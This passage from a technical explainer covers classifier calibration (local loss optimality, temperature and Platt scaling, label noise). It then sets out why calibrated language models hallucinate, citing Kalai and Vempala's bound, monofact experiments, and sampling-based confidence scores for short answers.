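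A classifier with the lowest possible log loss over the whole population would give each category its true probability and would therefore be calibrated. Real classifiers do not reach this minimum because their design limits which probabilities they can express. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, give an example with logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum of the inputs through an S-shaped curve. The two classes are equally common, and the single input is spread evenly from −3 to 1 in class A and from −1 to 3 in class B. Between −1 and 1, the true probability of class B is always 0.5, but the S-shaped curve with the lowest log loss rises from about 0.2 to about 0.8. Even when training finds this curve, cases with a score of 0.75 belong to class B only half the time.

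### Local loss optimality

Błasiok and colleagues found a much weaker condition that still guarantees calibration. A classifier is perfectly calibrated exactly when no rule for replacing its scores with new ones would lower its expected loss. Suppose a classifier is right on only 60% of the cases it scores at 0.7. Changing each 0.7 to 0.6 lowers their average log loss from 0.696 to 0.673, and their average squared error from 0.25 to 0.24. If it were right on 70% of those cases, no other score would give them a lower expected loss.

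This property is called local loss optimality because the classifier is compared only with relabelled versions of itself. The forecaster who says 30% every morning has this property, although other forecasters have a far lower loss.

An approximate version considers only gradual corrections, which change nearby scores by similar amounts. Let G be the largest reduction in average squared error that any such correction can achieve. Let S be the smooth calibration error, which is found by multiplying each difference between outcome and score by a weight that varies gradually along the scale, and choosing the weights that make the average product as large as possible. Błasiok and colleagues proved that

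S² ≤ G ≤ 2S.

For example, if no gradual correction lowers the squared error by more than 0.0004, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.02. A similar result holds for the log loss.

The condition helps to explain which classifiers are calibrated. Logistic regression can be miscalibrated because its S-shaped curve cannot take the corrected shape. A decision tree, which sorts cases into groups by a series of questions, can give each group any score, so training can remove these errors. A deep neural network can compute a gradual correction with one or two extra layers. If such a correction would noticeably lower the loss, further training or a developer who adds a layer would probably find it. Błasiok and colleagues offer this last step as a plausible explanation and have not proved that networks train this way. Researchers have since extended the idea to language models.

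The theorem concerns the loss over the whole population, but training lowers the loss on a sample. With a large network and a small sample, the population loss can rise while the sample loss falls.

### The overconfident networks of 2017

Guo and colleagues tested networks on six image collections and four document-classification tasks, using ECE with 15 bins. On the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, a 110-layer ResNet had an ECE of 16.53%, compared with 4.85% for LeNet, a five-layer design from 1998. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. Most of the networks had an ECE between 4% and 10%. These results surprised Guo and colleagues because Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana had reported in 2005 that neural networks were typically well calibrated on two-class tasks.

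On CIFAR-100, ECE rose when they made networks deeper or wider, reduced weight decay (a penalty on large parameters), or added batch normalization, which standardises the signals inside a network during training. They did not claim that these changes caused the miscalibration.

Their explanation is that late in training, once a network classifies almost all its training photographs correctly, it can lower the log loss further mainly by raising its confidence. For example, a two-class network might be right on every training case and on 90% of new ones. If its confidence rises from 0.9 to 0.99 on every case, the training loss falls from 0.105 to 0.010. On new cases, the loss for each error rises from 2.3 to 4.6, so the average loss rises from 0.33 to 0.47, while accuracy stays the same.

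Guo and colleagues observed this kind of split in a 110-layer ResNet. After 250 passes through the data, they reduced the size of the training steps, and the network's error rate and log loss on test photographs both dropped. From then on, the error rate fell from 29% to 27% while the test log loss rose, so the network was getting better at choosing a category but worse at assigning probabilities. In the terms of Błasiok and colleagues, it was close to locally optimal for the training loss but not for the loss on new cases.

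Overfitting may not be the only cause of overconfidence. In *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks*, Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2023) cite theoretical work in which even simple regression models with few parameters relative to the data are overconfident.

### Newer architectures

The 2017 results suggested that calibration would worsen as networks became larger and more accurate. Minderer and colleagues checked this in 2021 on 180 image classifiers from 16 families. Some of the most accurate were also among the best calibrated, notably MLP-Mixer and the Vision Transformer, which adapts a design for processing text. Neither uses convolutions, the small filters that ResNets slide across an image. Some of the 180 were underconfident.

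Within most families, larger networks still had a slightly higher ECE, but they made fewer errors. On artificially blurred or otherwise degraded photographs, larger networks were better calibrated than smaller ones.

According to Błasiok and colleagues, newer networks are better calibrated because they train on so much data that lowering the training loss also lowers the loss on new cases. Experiments by Minderer and colleagues give limited support to this explanation. They compared ResNet-based classifiers first trained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images. After adjustment with a single number, one such classifier had nearly the same ECE at all three sizes (0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185). But all the classifiers received their final training on the same 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of a larger final training set. Minderer and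 colleagues suspected that the architecture itself matters but did not show how.

Overconfidence persisted in the new designs. In 2023, Clarté and colleagues tested eight combinations of convolutional network and image dataset, and all were overconfident, with ECEs from 2.6% to 19.9%. On CIFAR-100, a 56-layer ResNet had an ECE of 14% and a 20-layer one had 10.2%, consistent with the depth effect reported in 2017.

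### Temperature scaling

If a simple change to the scores would lower the loss on new cases, developers can make that change after training. Guo and colleagues recommended temperature scaling, a method with a single parameter.

A network first computes a number for each category, called a logit, which can be positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities that add up to 1. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number T, the temperature, before this step:

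p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The ratio between the probabilities of categories a and b is exp((z_a − z_b) / T). A temperature T above 1 brings these ratios closer to 1, which makes the network less confident, and a temperature below 1 makes it more confident. The order of the categories stays the same, so the predictions and accuracy do not change.

Developers choose the T that minimises the log loss on held-out labelled cases. If we write β for 1/T, the loss for a case with label y is

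ln Σ_j exp(β z_j) − β z_y,

and its derivative with respect to β is Σ_j p_j z_j − z_y. At the best temperature, this averages to zero over the held-out cases. The average logit of the labelled category then equals the average that the probabilities predict.

Suppose a classifier with three categories gives the logits 4, 2 and 1 to each of 100 held-out photographs, but which category gets which logit varies between photographs. The category with logit 4 is correct for 63 of them, the one with logit 2 for 23, and the one with logit 1 for 14. The average logit of the correct category is 0.63 × 4 + 0.23 × 2 + 0.14 × 1 = 3.12.

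| Temperature | Probabilities | Predicted average logit | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.980, 0.018, 0.002 | 3.96 | 1.78 |
| 1 (unchanged) | 0.844, 0.114, 0.042 | 3.65 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 0.629, 0.231, 0.140 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.481, 0.292, 0.227 | 2.73 | 0.95 |

The best temperature is 2, and it lowers the confidence from 84% to 63%, which matches the accuracy.

Clarté and colleagues proposed choosing T so that the average confidence on the held-out cases equals the accuracy, which also gives 2 here. The two rules gave similar results on real networks. For a VGG network on CIFAR-100, minimising the log loss gave a temperature of 2.14 and reduced the ECE from 19.9% to 5.3%, while matching average confidence to accuracy gave 2.28 and reduced the ECE to 4.8%. Some error remained under both rules because a single temperature cannot correct every part of the confidence scale.

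For the 110-layer ResNet of Guo and colleagues, temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%. On Reuters, a collection of news articles in eight topics, the ECE rose slightly after scaling, from 0.85% to 0.91%. The classifier was already well calibrated there, and with 2,189 test articles, a single article changing from right to wrong can move the ECE by almost 0.05 percentage points. Guo and colleagues suggested that the choice of bins or the way the data was split might explain the increase.

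### Platt scaling, histogram binning and isotonic regression

For two classes, Platt scaling replaces the logit z with az + b and fits a and b on held-out cases. The b term can correct a bias towards one class, which temperature scaling can't do. The earlier spam filter gave scores of 0.8 and 0.2 that should have been 0.9 and 0.3. A temperature moves the two scores in opposite directions, either both towards 0.5 or both away from it. Platt scaling with a = 1.10 and b = 0.67 raises both to the right values.

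Histogram binning divides the scores into bins and replaces every score in a bin with the share of held-out cases in that bin for which the event happened. We did this in the worked example when we changed 0.95, 0.75 and 0.55 to 0.88, 0.70 and 0.60. Isotonic regression chooses the bins and their values together so that the new scores never fall as the old ones rise. If five cases, ordered from lowest to highest score, have outcomes 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, the corrected scores are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. The second and third cases share a value because their outcomes are in the wrong order.

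With more than two classes, Guo and colleagues applied the two binning methods to each class separately and then rescaled the results to add up to 1. This can change the predicted class, and it often lowered accuracy. Some of their results, as ECE in percent, were:

| Test set and network | Before | Temperature scaling | Histogram binning | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet (110 layers) | 16.53 | 1.26 | 2.66 | 4.99 |
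| ImageNet, ResNet (152 layers) | 5.48 | 1.86 | 4.36 | 4.77 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet (110 layers) | 4.60 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Film reviews, two classes | 6.63 | 1.84 | 1.93 | 1.65 |
| Reuters | 0.85 | 0.91 | 1.75 | 1.15 |

Temperature scaling has its clearest advantage when there are many classes. The 5,000 held-out photographs of CIFAR-100 include only about 50 per class, which is very little data for fitting a separate correction to each. Matrix scaling, which extends Platt scaling to many classes, has 10,100 parameters on CIFAR-100 and raised the ResNet's ECE from 16.53% to 25.49%. With two classes, matrix scaling is the same as Platt scaling, and its ECE on the film reviews was 1.84%, equal to that of temperature scaling.

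*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) showed mathematically that temperature scaling has exactly one best temperature if the classifier gets at least one held-out case wrong. If it gets none wrong, the log loss keeps falling as the temperature approaches zero, which pushes every confidence score towards 1. This can happen by chance when the held-out set is small. For example, a classifier with 95% accuracy has a 36% chance of getting 20 cases in a row right. Forbidding temperatures below 1 prevents the problem.

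They also showed that temperature scaling raises the entropy of a prediction to a chosen level with the smallest possible change to the original probabilities. Entropy measures how evenly the probabilities are spread, and the change is calculated as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. They then proved that temperature scaling is the only linear correction of the logits that never changes the predicted class. A more flexible correction must therefore either be nonlinear or risk changing some predicted classes.

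None of these results guarantees that the corrected scores are calibrated. Mattei and Loureiro regard the success of temperature scaling as an open question because the best correction is generally nonlinear even in very simple cases. They also report that later researchers made matrix scaling competitive by penalising extreme parameter values, so its poor results in 2017 were partly due to how Guo and colleagues fitted it.

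### Calibrated to the labels

The log loss depends only on the labels, even when they are wrong. Suppose annotators sort photographs into cats and dogs and mislabel one in ten at random. For an unmistakable cat, the "cat" score with the lowest expected loss is 0.9, because 90% of such photographs are labeled "cat". If the test labels contain the same kind of errors, a classifier that gives such scores appears perfectly calibrated, although it is underconfident about which animal is in the photograph.

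Systematic labeling errors are harder to notice than random ones. If annotators always label wolves in snow as huskies, a well-trained classifier gives "husky" a score near 1 for these photographs. Testing doesn't reveal the error if the same annotators labeled the test set, because the test labels are wrong in the same way.

Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, gives a formula for random errors. Suppose a share ε of the labels is wrong and each wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other k − 1 categories. If A is the true accuracy, the accuracy measured on these labels is

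(1 − ε)A + (ε / (k − 1))(1 − A).

With five categories and 20% wrong labels, a group with a true accuracy of 0.95 has a measured accuracy of 0.76. If the classifier's scores for that group were correctly 0.95, temperature scaling on these labels would make them about 19 points too low. Penso found that fitting the temperature on wrong labels can leave a network worse calibrated than no correction. If the error rate is known, one can solve the formula for the true accuracy, A, and fit the temperature to that instead. This works only if the errors are as random as the formula assumes, and they aren't always. Medical annotators, for example, tend to disagree about ambiguous images.

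In November 2026, Khan and Misri deliberately corrupted a classifier's training labels for their paper *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*. The classifier reads a message and a question with fixed options, such as which department should handle a complaint, and gives each option a probability. They trained it on 2,818 messages and tested it on 1,065 others with unaltered labels. In one condition, they replaced labels with the option the classifier was most likely to confuse with the correct one.

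| Corrupted training labels | Accuracy | Average confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (average of four runs) | 86.9% | +6.6 points |
| 10%, at random | 86.7% | −4.6 points |
| 20%, at random | 83.5% | −12.3 points |
| 40%, at random | 78.1% | −24.3 points |
| 20%, most confusable option | 79.4% | −7.2 points |

The classifier went from overconfident to underconfident in all four conditions with corrupted labels. With 10% random errors, accuracy barely changed, and ECE fell only from 7.0% to 6.4% because it doesn't reflect the direction of the gap between confidence and accuracy. By a rough calculation with Penso's formula, scores calibrated to the corrupted labels would have gaps of about −8, −15 and −27 points at the three levels of random error. The measured gaps are about three points smaller at each level, so the classifier's confidence had mostly adapted to the wrong labels.

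The evidence is limited because Khan and Misri ran each corrupted condition only once. Their training program also fitted temperatures on a held-back part of the same corrupted data, so the experiment can't separate the effect of training on wrong labels from the effect of fitting temperatures to them. The test labels may also contain errors, since a language model wrote both the messages and their labels, and a second language model disagreed with 3.5% of the test labels.

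## Why a model that predicts text well can still state falsehoods

Unlike a classifier, a language model that writes its own statements is trained to predict one kind of event and tested for calibration on another. The calibration test also works differently.

| | Classification | Text generation |
|---|---|---|
| Event in training | Which label the case carries | Which token comes next in an existing text |
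| Event in the test | Whether the predicted label matches the recorded one | Whether the statement is true, or has support in its source |
| Possible answers | A fixed list of categories | Any text, with many wordings for the same statement |
| Who chooses the case | The examiner, who draws from labelled cases | The examiner chooses the prompt (the text given to the model), and the model chooses the statement |
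| Where the correctness label comes from | An annotator or a record, before the test | A judge, after the model has written the statement |

Log loss is a proper loss, so a model minimizes its expected loss by giving the true probability of the event it is trained to predict. For a language model, that event is a text continuing in a certain way, whether or not the text is true.

### Likely text and true statements

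*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) gives an example that begins "Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday." A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful because people often type that word next. But a program that makes up whole sentences of this kind will nearly always write something false.

Suppose everyone eats one of 20 dishes at one of 50 restaurants for lunch each day, all combinations are equally common, and every text about lunch is true. A model whose training data doesn't mention Alexa's lunch on Tuesday gives each dish a probability of 1/20 and each restaurant 1/50. These probabilities are correct, but if the model writes a sentence about her lunch by drawing a dish and a restaurant at these probabilities, the sentence will be false 999 times in 1,000.

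The same thing would happen to a calibrated weather forecaster who had to announce "rain" or "dry" instead of a percentage, because his announcements would leave out the probability. If his forecast is 30% every day and he announces rain at random with that probability, he is wrong on 42% of days even though the forecast is right. On 21% of days he announces rain and it stays dry, and on another 21% he announces a dry day and it rains.

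In the lunch example, the probability of the completed sentence, 1 in 1,000, happens to equal its chance of being true. This is only because all the texts are true and each fact has a single wording. If 60% of the texts on some subject repeat a myth, a calibrated model gives the myth a probability of 0.6, although it is false. If a true answer has ten equally common wordings, each gets a probability of at most 0.1 even when the model never gets the fact wrong. (Adding up the probabilities of answers with the same meaning solves this second problem.)

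Calibrated token probabilities do not even guarantee that the text makes sense. Trigram models, an older kind of language model, predict each word from the previous two. Kalai and Vempala point out that these models are naturally calibrated for the next word but mostly write gibberish.

### Calibration over facts

Kalai and Vempala therefore define calibration for pieces of information instead of words. They consider arbitrary claims, such as what someone had for lunch, whose truth cannot be worked out from a rule. Let p be the probability that a text from the same source as the training data makes a given claim, in any wording, and let g be the probability that a text written by the model does. The model is calibrated if, among all claims with the same g, the average p equals g.

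For example, a model might generate each of 1,000 claims with probability 0.0001, so that together they make up 10% of its output. It is calibrated on this group if the claims also make up 10% of the texts in the source, even if some are more common there than others. One claim could be true and account for the entire 10%, while the other 999 are false and never appear. The claims' average probability in the source is still 0.0001, so the model is perfectly calibrated on this group, although 99.9% of the statements it generates from the group are false.

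Miscalibration is half the sum, over all claims, of the absolute difference between g and the average p of the claim's group. It ranges from 0 to 1.

### The theorem

A plausible false statement from a language model is usually called a "hallucination". Kalai and Vempala proved a minimum rate of hallucination under conditions that mostly favour the model. They assumed that the training texts are drawn independently from an unchanging source and contain only true claims, at most one per text, and that the model writes without a prompt.

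Two further assumptions make unseen facts impossible to guess. The first is that false claims far outnumber true ones, by at least e^s to one. The second is that claims are "regular", meaning that after training, every unseen claim is equally likely to be true and has the same expected frequency in the source.

The minimum depends on the missing mass, the probability that the next text from the source states a fact absent from the training data. The Good–Turing estimate of this probability, which I. J. Good published in 1953, is the number of facts seen exactly once divided by the number of training statements. If ten statements contain the facts A, A, A, B, B, C, C, D, E and F, the estimate is 3/10. This is the probability that a statement picked at random from the ten contains a fact absent from the other nine, since only D, E and F appear once.

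Let M be this estimate, n the number of training statements and δ the accepted risk that the bound fails. With probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the training method,

hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 3e^(−s)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ) / n).

The third term accounts mainly for claims the model invents that happen to be true, and it is small when falsehoods greatly outnumber facts. The last term accounts for sampling error in the Good–Turing estimate.

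Suppose there are a million training statements, 200,000 of them facts seen once, and a million possible falsehoods for every fact. For δ = 0.01, the terms are:

| Term | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Facts seen once | 200,000 / 1,000,000 | 0.2000 |
| Lucky guesses | 3 × 0.000001 / 0.01 | 0.0003 |
| Sampling error | √(6 × 6.40 / 1,000,000) | 0.0062 |
| Bound | 0.2000 − 0.0003 − 0.0062 | 0.1935 minus miscalibration |

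A perfectly calibrated model would therefore state falsehoods at least 19% of the time, and one with a miscalibration of 0.1 at least 9% of the time. In the introduction to the March 2024 version, Kalai and Vempala round the constants for δ = 0.01 to 300 and 7, which gives 0.1927. The explanation below their formula has 60 and 6, which do not match the full theorem.

The bound holds because a calibrated model must give unseen claims about the same total probability as they have in the source, here about 20%. Nothing in the training data distinguishes the true unseen claims from the false ones, and there are a million false claims for each true one, so nearly all of that 20% goes to falsehoods. A model could avoid this by only repeating facts from its training data. It would then give unseen claims zero probability, so its miscalibration would be at least 0.2 and the bound would fall to zero.

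Kalai and Vempala also showed that the bound cannot be much higher. They describe a model that usually repeats a random fact from training but, with probability M, states a random unseen claim. In the example, this model states falsehoods at most 20% of the time, and with 99% probability its miscalibration is below 0.008.

The theorem depends on calibration, because a model can have a low log loss and still rarely hallucinate. Kalai and Vempala note that we can make any language model write only "yay" 99% of the time. It then hallucinates less than 1% of the time, and its log loss rises by at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits per document, which is little for a long document. But ordinary training would not leave the model in this state, because removing the extra "yays" would lower the loss.

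### Which falsehoods the theorem covers

The bound applies separately to each kind of fact. If half of all posts about lunches state a fact that appears nowhere else, a calibrated model should make up about half of its statements about lunches. Titles of published articles usually appear in several places, such as indexes and their authors' CVs, so few appear only once and the bound for them is close to zero. Yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations, and a court fined lawyers $5,000 for submitting made-up cases. Kalai and Vempala suggest that these hallucinations have another cause, such as a model's limited capacity to store so many titles.

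The theorem also doesn't cover facts that follow a rule. A model can learn to compare numbers and correctly state that 572 is less than 120,523 without having seen that statement. Many other facts are partly predictable. For example, some people eat the same lunch every day. Kalai and Vempala allow for such patterns with a number r, which limits how much more likely than average any unseen claim can be and multiplies the third term of the bound. In the example, r = 100 lowers the bound from 0.19 to 0.16, and when r is above about 650, the bound is negative and therefore uninformative.

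There is also no statistical reason why a model must contradict a source text it has been given. If a program can check each statement against the source, it can discard the unsupported ones. Prompts can raise or lower the hallucination rate. A model doesn't need to invent facts that the prompt already contains, but a prompt that asks for the names of "the 15 Elves of San Salami" has no true answer apart from a refusal.

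Post-training can reduce hallucination but make a model less well calibrated. Kalai and Vempala reprint OpenAI's reliability diagrams for GPT-4, which show that the base model was well calibrated on a multiple-choice exam and the post-trained model was less so. They see this as consistent with their theory. The evidence is weak because the diagrams cover the probabilities of four answer options, which they acknowledge is different from calibration over facts.

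### Why this is not what a user wants from "80%"

A user who reads "80% sure" wants 80% of such statements to be true. Kalai and Vempala's definition instead compares how often the model makes a claim with how often the source of its training text does, so a model can meet one standard and fail the other.

A model that always repeats the same memorised fact with 100% confidence is always right, so its confidence scores are calibrated. But its miscalibration in Kalai and Vempala's sense is close to 1, because its output almost never matches the source's. Conversely, if the model that invents lunches gave each sentence a 0.1% chance of being true, 999 in 1,000 sentences would still be false, but its confidence scores would be calibrated. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out reliable confidence scores, even for made-up statements.

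### Generating is harder than checking

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to other kinds of error, to prompts and to answers such as "I don't know". It compares writing an output with classifying an output as valid or invalid. Half of the outputs to be classified come from error-free training text, and the other half are random choices from all plausible errors.

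Any language model can act as the classifier. If there are E possible errors, it labels an output valid when its probability of writing that output is above 1/E. Let c be the share of cases it labels wrongly, and V the number of valid outputs. Then

error rate when writing ≥ 2c − V/E − d,

where d is the difference between the share of the model's own outputs above the threshold and the share of training texts above it.

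In the proof, 2c is the share of errors above the threshold plus the share of training texts below it, because each half of the test has equal weight. The model writes each error above the threshold with a probability greater than 1/E, so the probability that it writes one of them is at least their share of all errors. The share of training texts below the threshold differs by at most d from the share of the model's own outputs below it. Those outputs are either errors or valid texts. Each valid text below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/E, so their total probability is at most V/E.

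For example, we ask a model for the birthday of someone who does not appear in its training data. There are 364 wrong dates, and the model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so it labels every date invalid. It classifies all the errors correctly and all the valid cases incorrectly, so c = 0.5. No date is above the threshold, so d = 0. The bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%, and the actual error rate, 364/365, also rounds to 99.73%.

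Kalai and colleagues expect d to be small in a base model. If d were large, multiplying the probabilities of all outputs above the threshold by a suitable number would lower the log loss. This argument closely resembles local loss optimality for classifiers.

They also derive a new version of the bound for facts seen once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, base models should get at least about 20% of them wrong. The bound subtracts a correction of (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples, so the guarantee is weaker for small datasets. At 99% confidence and with d = 0, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 8% for a million examples and 18% for 100 million.

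The comparison with classification also explains errors unrelated to rare facts. A trigram model should complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". It predicts each word from only the previous two, which are "out of" in both cases, so it gives the same probabilities and is wrong at least half the time on average. When Kalai and colleagues asked a newer model, DeepSeek-V3, ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 each time. The model receives the word as a few multi-letter tokens, which makes its letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled out the word and found the single D.

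The peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), contrasts birthdays with country capitals, which models rarely get wrong because training data mention them repeatedly. It also concludes, surprisingly, that aligned models, those whose post-training has worked as intended, should be poorly calibrated. "Poorly calibrated" here means that the difference d is large. Suppose that, for people whose birthdays the model has never seen, the source gives the date 90% of the time and "I don't know" 10% of the time. A post-trained model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but its d is 0.9. This d reflects how much more often the model abstains than the source does, and has no bearing on whether its confidence scores are right.

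### Experiments on facts seen once

It is hard to count the facts that appear only once in a web-sized training set, so Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, built datasets in which they controlled how often each fact appeared. They started with facts from the film database IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They repeated some facts more than others and drew 10,000 entries at random for each dataset. Across the datasets, the share of facts seen once ranged from about 0 to 100%.

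In one experiment, researchers trained bigram models, which choose each item based only on the previous one, and had each model write 10,000 statements. These models hallucinate when they combine parts of different facts, such as the director of one film and the year of another. As the share of facts that appeared only once in training rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line from about 0 to 50%.

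The 50% rate at the upper end is well below 100%, but miscalibration also rose with the share of facts seen once. If the theorem's assumptions hold, miscalibration there must have been at least about 0.44. Miao and Kearns did not use the bound to predict exact rates, because the relation between the three quantities varied with the model and the data.

They then deliberately raised miscalibration by counting some of the training statements twice, while keeping the share of facts seen once the same. Doubling 312 statements, about 6% of a training set, halved the hallucination rate in some cases. Doubling every statement changed neither the proportions nor the hallucination rate.

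For a more realistic test, Miao and Kearns further trained two sizes each of T5 and GPT-2, which are small by current standards, on 10,000 invented biographies. Each biography gave seven details, such as a hometown and an employer. Again, models hallucinated less when fewer biographies appeared only once. In one run with the smallest T5, about 28% of the facts appeared once. Two-thirds of the way through training, Miao and Kearns began repeating 5% of the examples ten times. The hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%. Errors on direct questions stayed about the same, but would have kept falling without the repetition.

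The effect of repeating training examples depended on the type of model. In GPT-2, late repetition increased hallucination, while early repetition reduced it by 8–10%. In T5, early repetition made no difference to the final rate, and repetition at both stages helped neither type. The theorem cannot predict these differences because it only gives a minimum hallucination rate. Higher miscalibration lowers that minimum, but the actual rate can still rise.

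These results support the link between rare facts and hallucination, but only in small models and on artificial text. Kalai and Vempala themselves reviewed the paper. Miao and Kearns also describe a model as calibrated when, among the statements it gives a probability near q, a share q are factual. That description is closer to what a user wants from a confidence score than to the formal definition they used to measure calibration.

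### Is calibration to blame?

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, although the title of Kalai and Vempala's paper suggests that it is unavoidable and others have claimed so outright. A program with a database of answers and a calculator could answer the questions it covers and say "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, makes the same point about abstaining. However, most tests of language models give no credit for abstaining, so they reward guessing unless they penalise wrong answers.

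Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, raise a different objection, that falsehoods should not be blamed on calibration. They looked at a model's innovation rate, which is how often it makes statements that are absent from its training data. Under the same assumptions about unseen claims, a model that makes any such statements almost certainly has some chance of stating a falsehood, whether or not it is calibrated. In the example with a million falsehoods per fact, there is a 99% probability that at least 99.99% of its new statements are false. Giving up calibration therefore helps only if the model also makes fewer new statements.

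This conclusion assumes that nothing distinguishes unseen truths from unseen falsehoods, but a calculator can correctly compute a sum that nobody has ever written down. Das and Srivastava acknowledge that the framework does not define truth by meaning. A "fact" is any statement that the source could produce, so for a model trained on Wikipedia, every statement absent from Wikipedia counts as a hallucination. They suggest that feedback on what a model writes could reduce hallucination even if the model continues to make new statements.

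They also point out a weakness in one of Kalai and Vempala's results. Without the assumption that all unseen claims have the same expected frequency, the third term of the bound must be multiplied by the number of training statements. In the example, it grows from 0.0003 to 300, which makes the bound uninformative. Das and Srivastava's bound on new statements avoids this problem, but to express it in terms of missing mass, they have to divide by roughly the number of facts. With at least 200,000 facts, the minimum hallucination rate guaranteed by a missing mass of 0.2 is at most about one in a million.

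Their experiment gives only limited support for using the innovation rate to estimate hallucination. They trained simple models on 2,350 customer reviews to predict each word from the one to six words before it, then labelled about 900 of the generated texts themselves and asked four language models to judge them too. The share of new texts closely tracked the share judged to be hallucinations. But the judges assessed whether each text could plausibly be a review, not whether it was true.

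## Measuring calibration on short answers

Testing a language model on questions with short answers, such as "What is the capital of France?", is a lot like testing a classifier, because the examiner chooses the questions and has the correct answers in advance. However, the model can write any text instead of choosing from a fixed list of categories, and there are several ways to obtain a confidence score.

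### One answer in many wordings

The most direct score is the probability the model gives to the text of its answer. This is the product of the probabilities of the words, each calculated from the words before it (Giovannotti and Gammerman, 2024, *Calibrated Large Language Models for Binary Question Answering*).

Suppose a model has a 0.32 probability of starting its answer with "It's" and a 0.94 probability of then writing "Paris". The probability of "It's Paris" is 0.32 × 0.94 = 0.30. If the model also writes "Paris" alone with probability 0.45 and "The capital of France is Paris" with probability 0.15, it names Paris 90% of the time. But if the confidence score is the probability of the exact wording, it would be 0.45, 0.30 or 0.15, depending on which answer the model wrote. Long answers get especially low scores. A ten-token sentence has a probability of only 0.60 even if each token's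 probability is 0.95.

Questions with one-token answers avoid most of this problem. Giovannotti and Gammerman gave Meta's Llama 2 yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages and looked only at the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the first token. If these are 0.3 and 0.1, with the rest spread over other tokens, rescaling them to add up to 1 gives 0.75 and 0.25. Llama 2 has one token for "Yes" at the start of a word and another that can appear anywhere in a word, so the examiner must still choose which to count. Giovannotti and Gammerman warn that this choice can affect the results significantly.

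### Fifty answers to each question

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple used a score based on meaning for open questions. They gave a model five solved examples and a question, sampled 50 answers using the model's own token probabilities, and grouped the answers by meaning. For mathematics, a simple program could usually extract and compare the final results. For other subjects, they used a second language model to group answers with the same meaning, such as "Seattle" and "Seattle, WA".

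The largest group is the model's prediction, and its share of the 50 answers is the confidence score. The prediction is correct if it means the same as the reference answer. Each question then has one score and one outcome, as in a classifier test. However, the program that groups the answers can make mistakes. Nakkiran and colleagues measured calibration with the smooth ECE at a fixed width of 0.05, which makes the results more comparable with a binned ECE.

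Suppose we ask a model 50 times where a little-known painter was born, and the answer is Paris 35 times, Rome 10 times and Berlin 5 times. The prediction is Paris, with a confidence of 0.70. The model is calibrated at this score if the most common answer is correct for 70% of the questions on which it makes up 70% of the answers.

A chatbot user usually sees one answer, not the most common of 50. If all three shares are calibrated, the probability that one randomly drawn answer is right is

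0.70 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.54.

A confidence of 0.70 is right for the most common answer but 16 points too high for a randomly chosen one. To score single answers, the examiner should set each answer's confidence to its own group's share, so "Rome" gets 0.20.

Fifty answers give only a rough estimate of the model's probabilities. If 35 agree, the true share could easily be anywhere from 56% to 81%. The largest group's share also overestimates the model's probability of giving that answer, on average, because chance helps decide which group is largest. If a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, the larger group makes up about 56% of 50 answers on average, and about 62% of 10.

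In *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) avoid this bias by choosing the most common answer in one half of the sample and measuring its share in the other half. If the two leading answers are close in probability, this method sometimes picks the less likely one, but its estimate of that answer's probability is still unbiased. In their tests, the method lowered the ECE by only 0.6 to 2 percentage points compared with the usual method.

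### Why next-token training can calibrate answers

Training a base model never involves grouping answers by meaning, so it is surprising that the shares are calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues explain this with local loss optimality, the condition that no simple correction of a model's probabilities would lower its expected loss.

Suppose that on questions where the largest group has a 70% share, that group's answer is right only 60% of the time. We can multiply the probability of every wording in the largest group by 0.643 and then rescale all the probabilities so they add up to 1. The group's share falls to 60%, and the average log loss on the reference answers falls by as much as it did for the classifier whose scores of 0.7 should have been 0.6.

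Corrections of this kind raise or lower the probabilities of all wordings in the largest group together, by an amount that depends only on the group's share. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that, for any way of grouping the answers, the largest share is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such correction would lower the expected loss.

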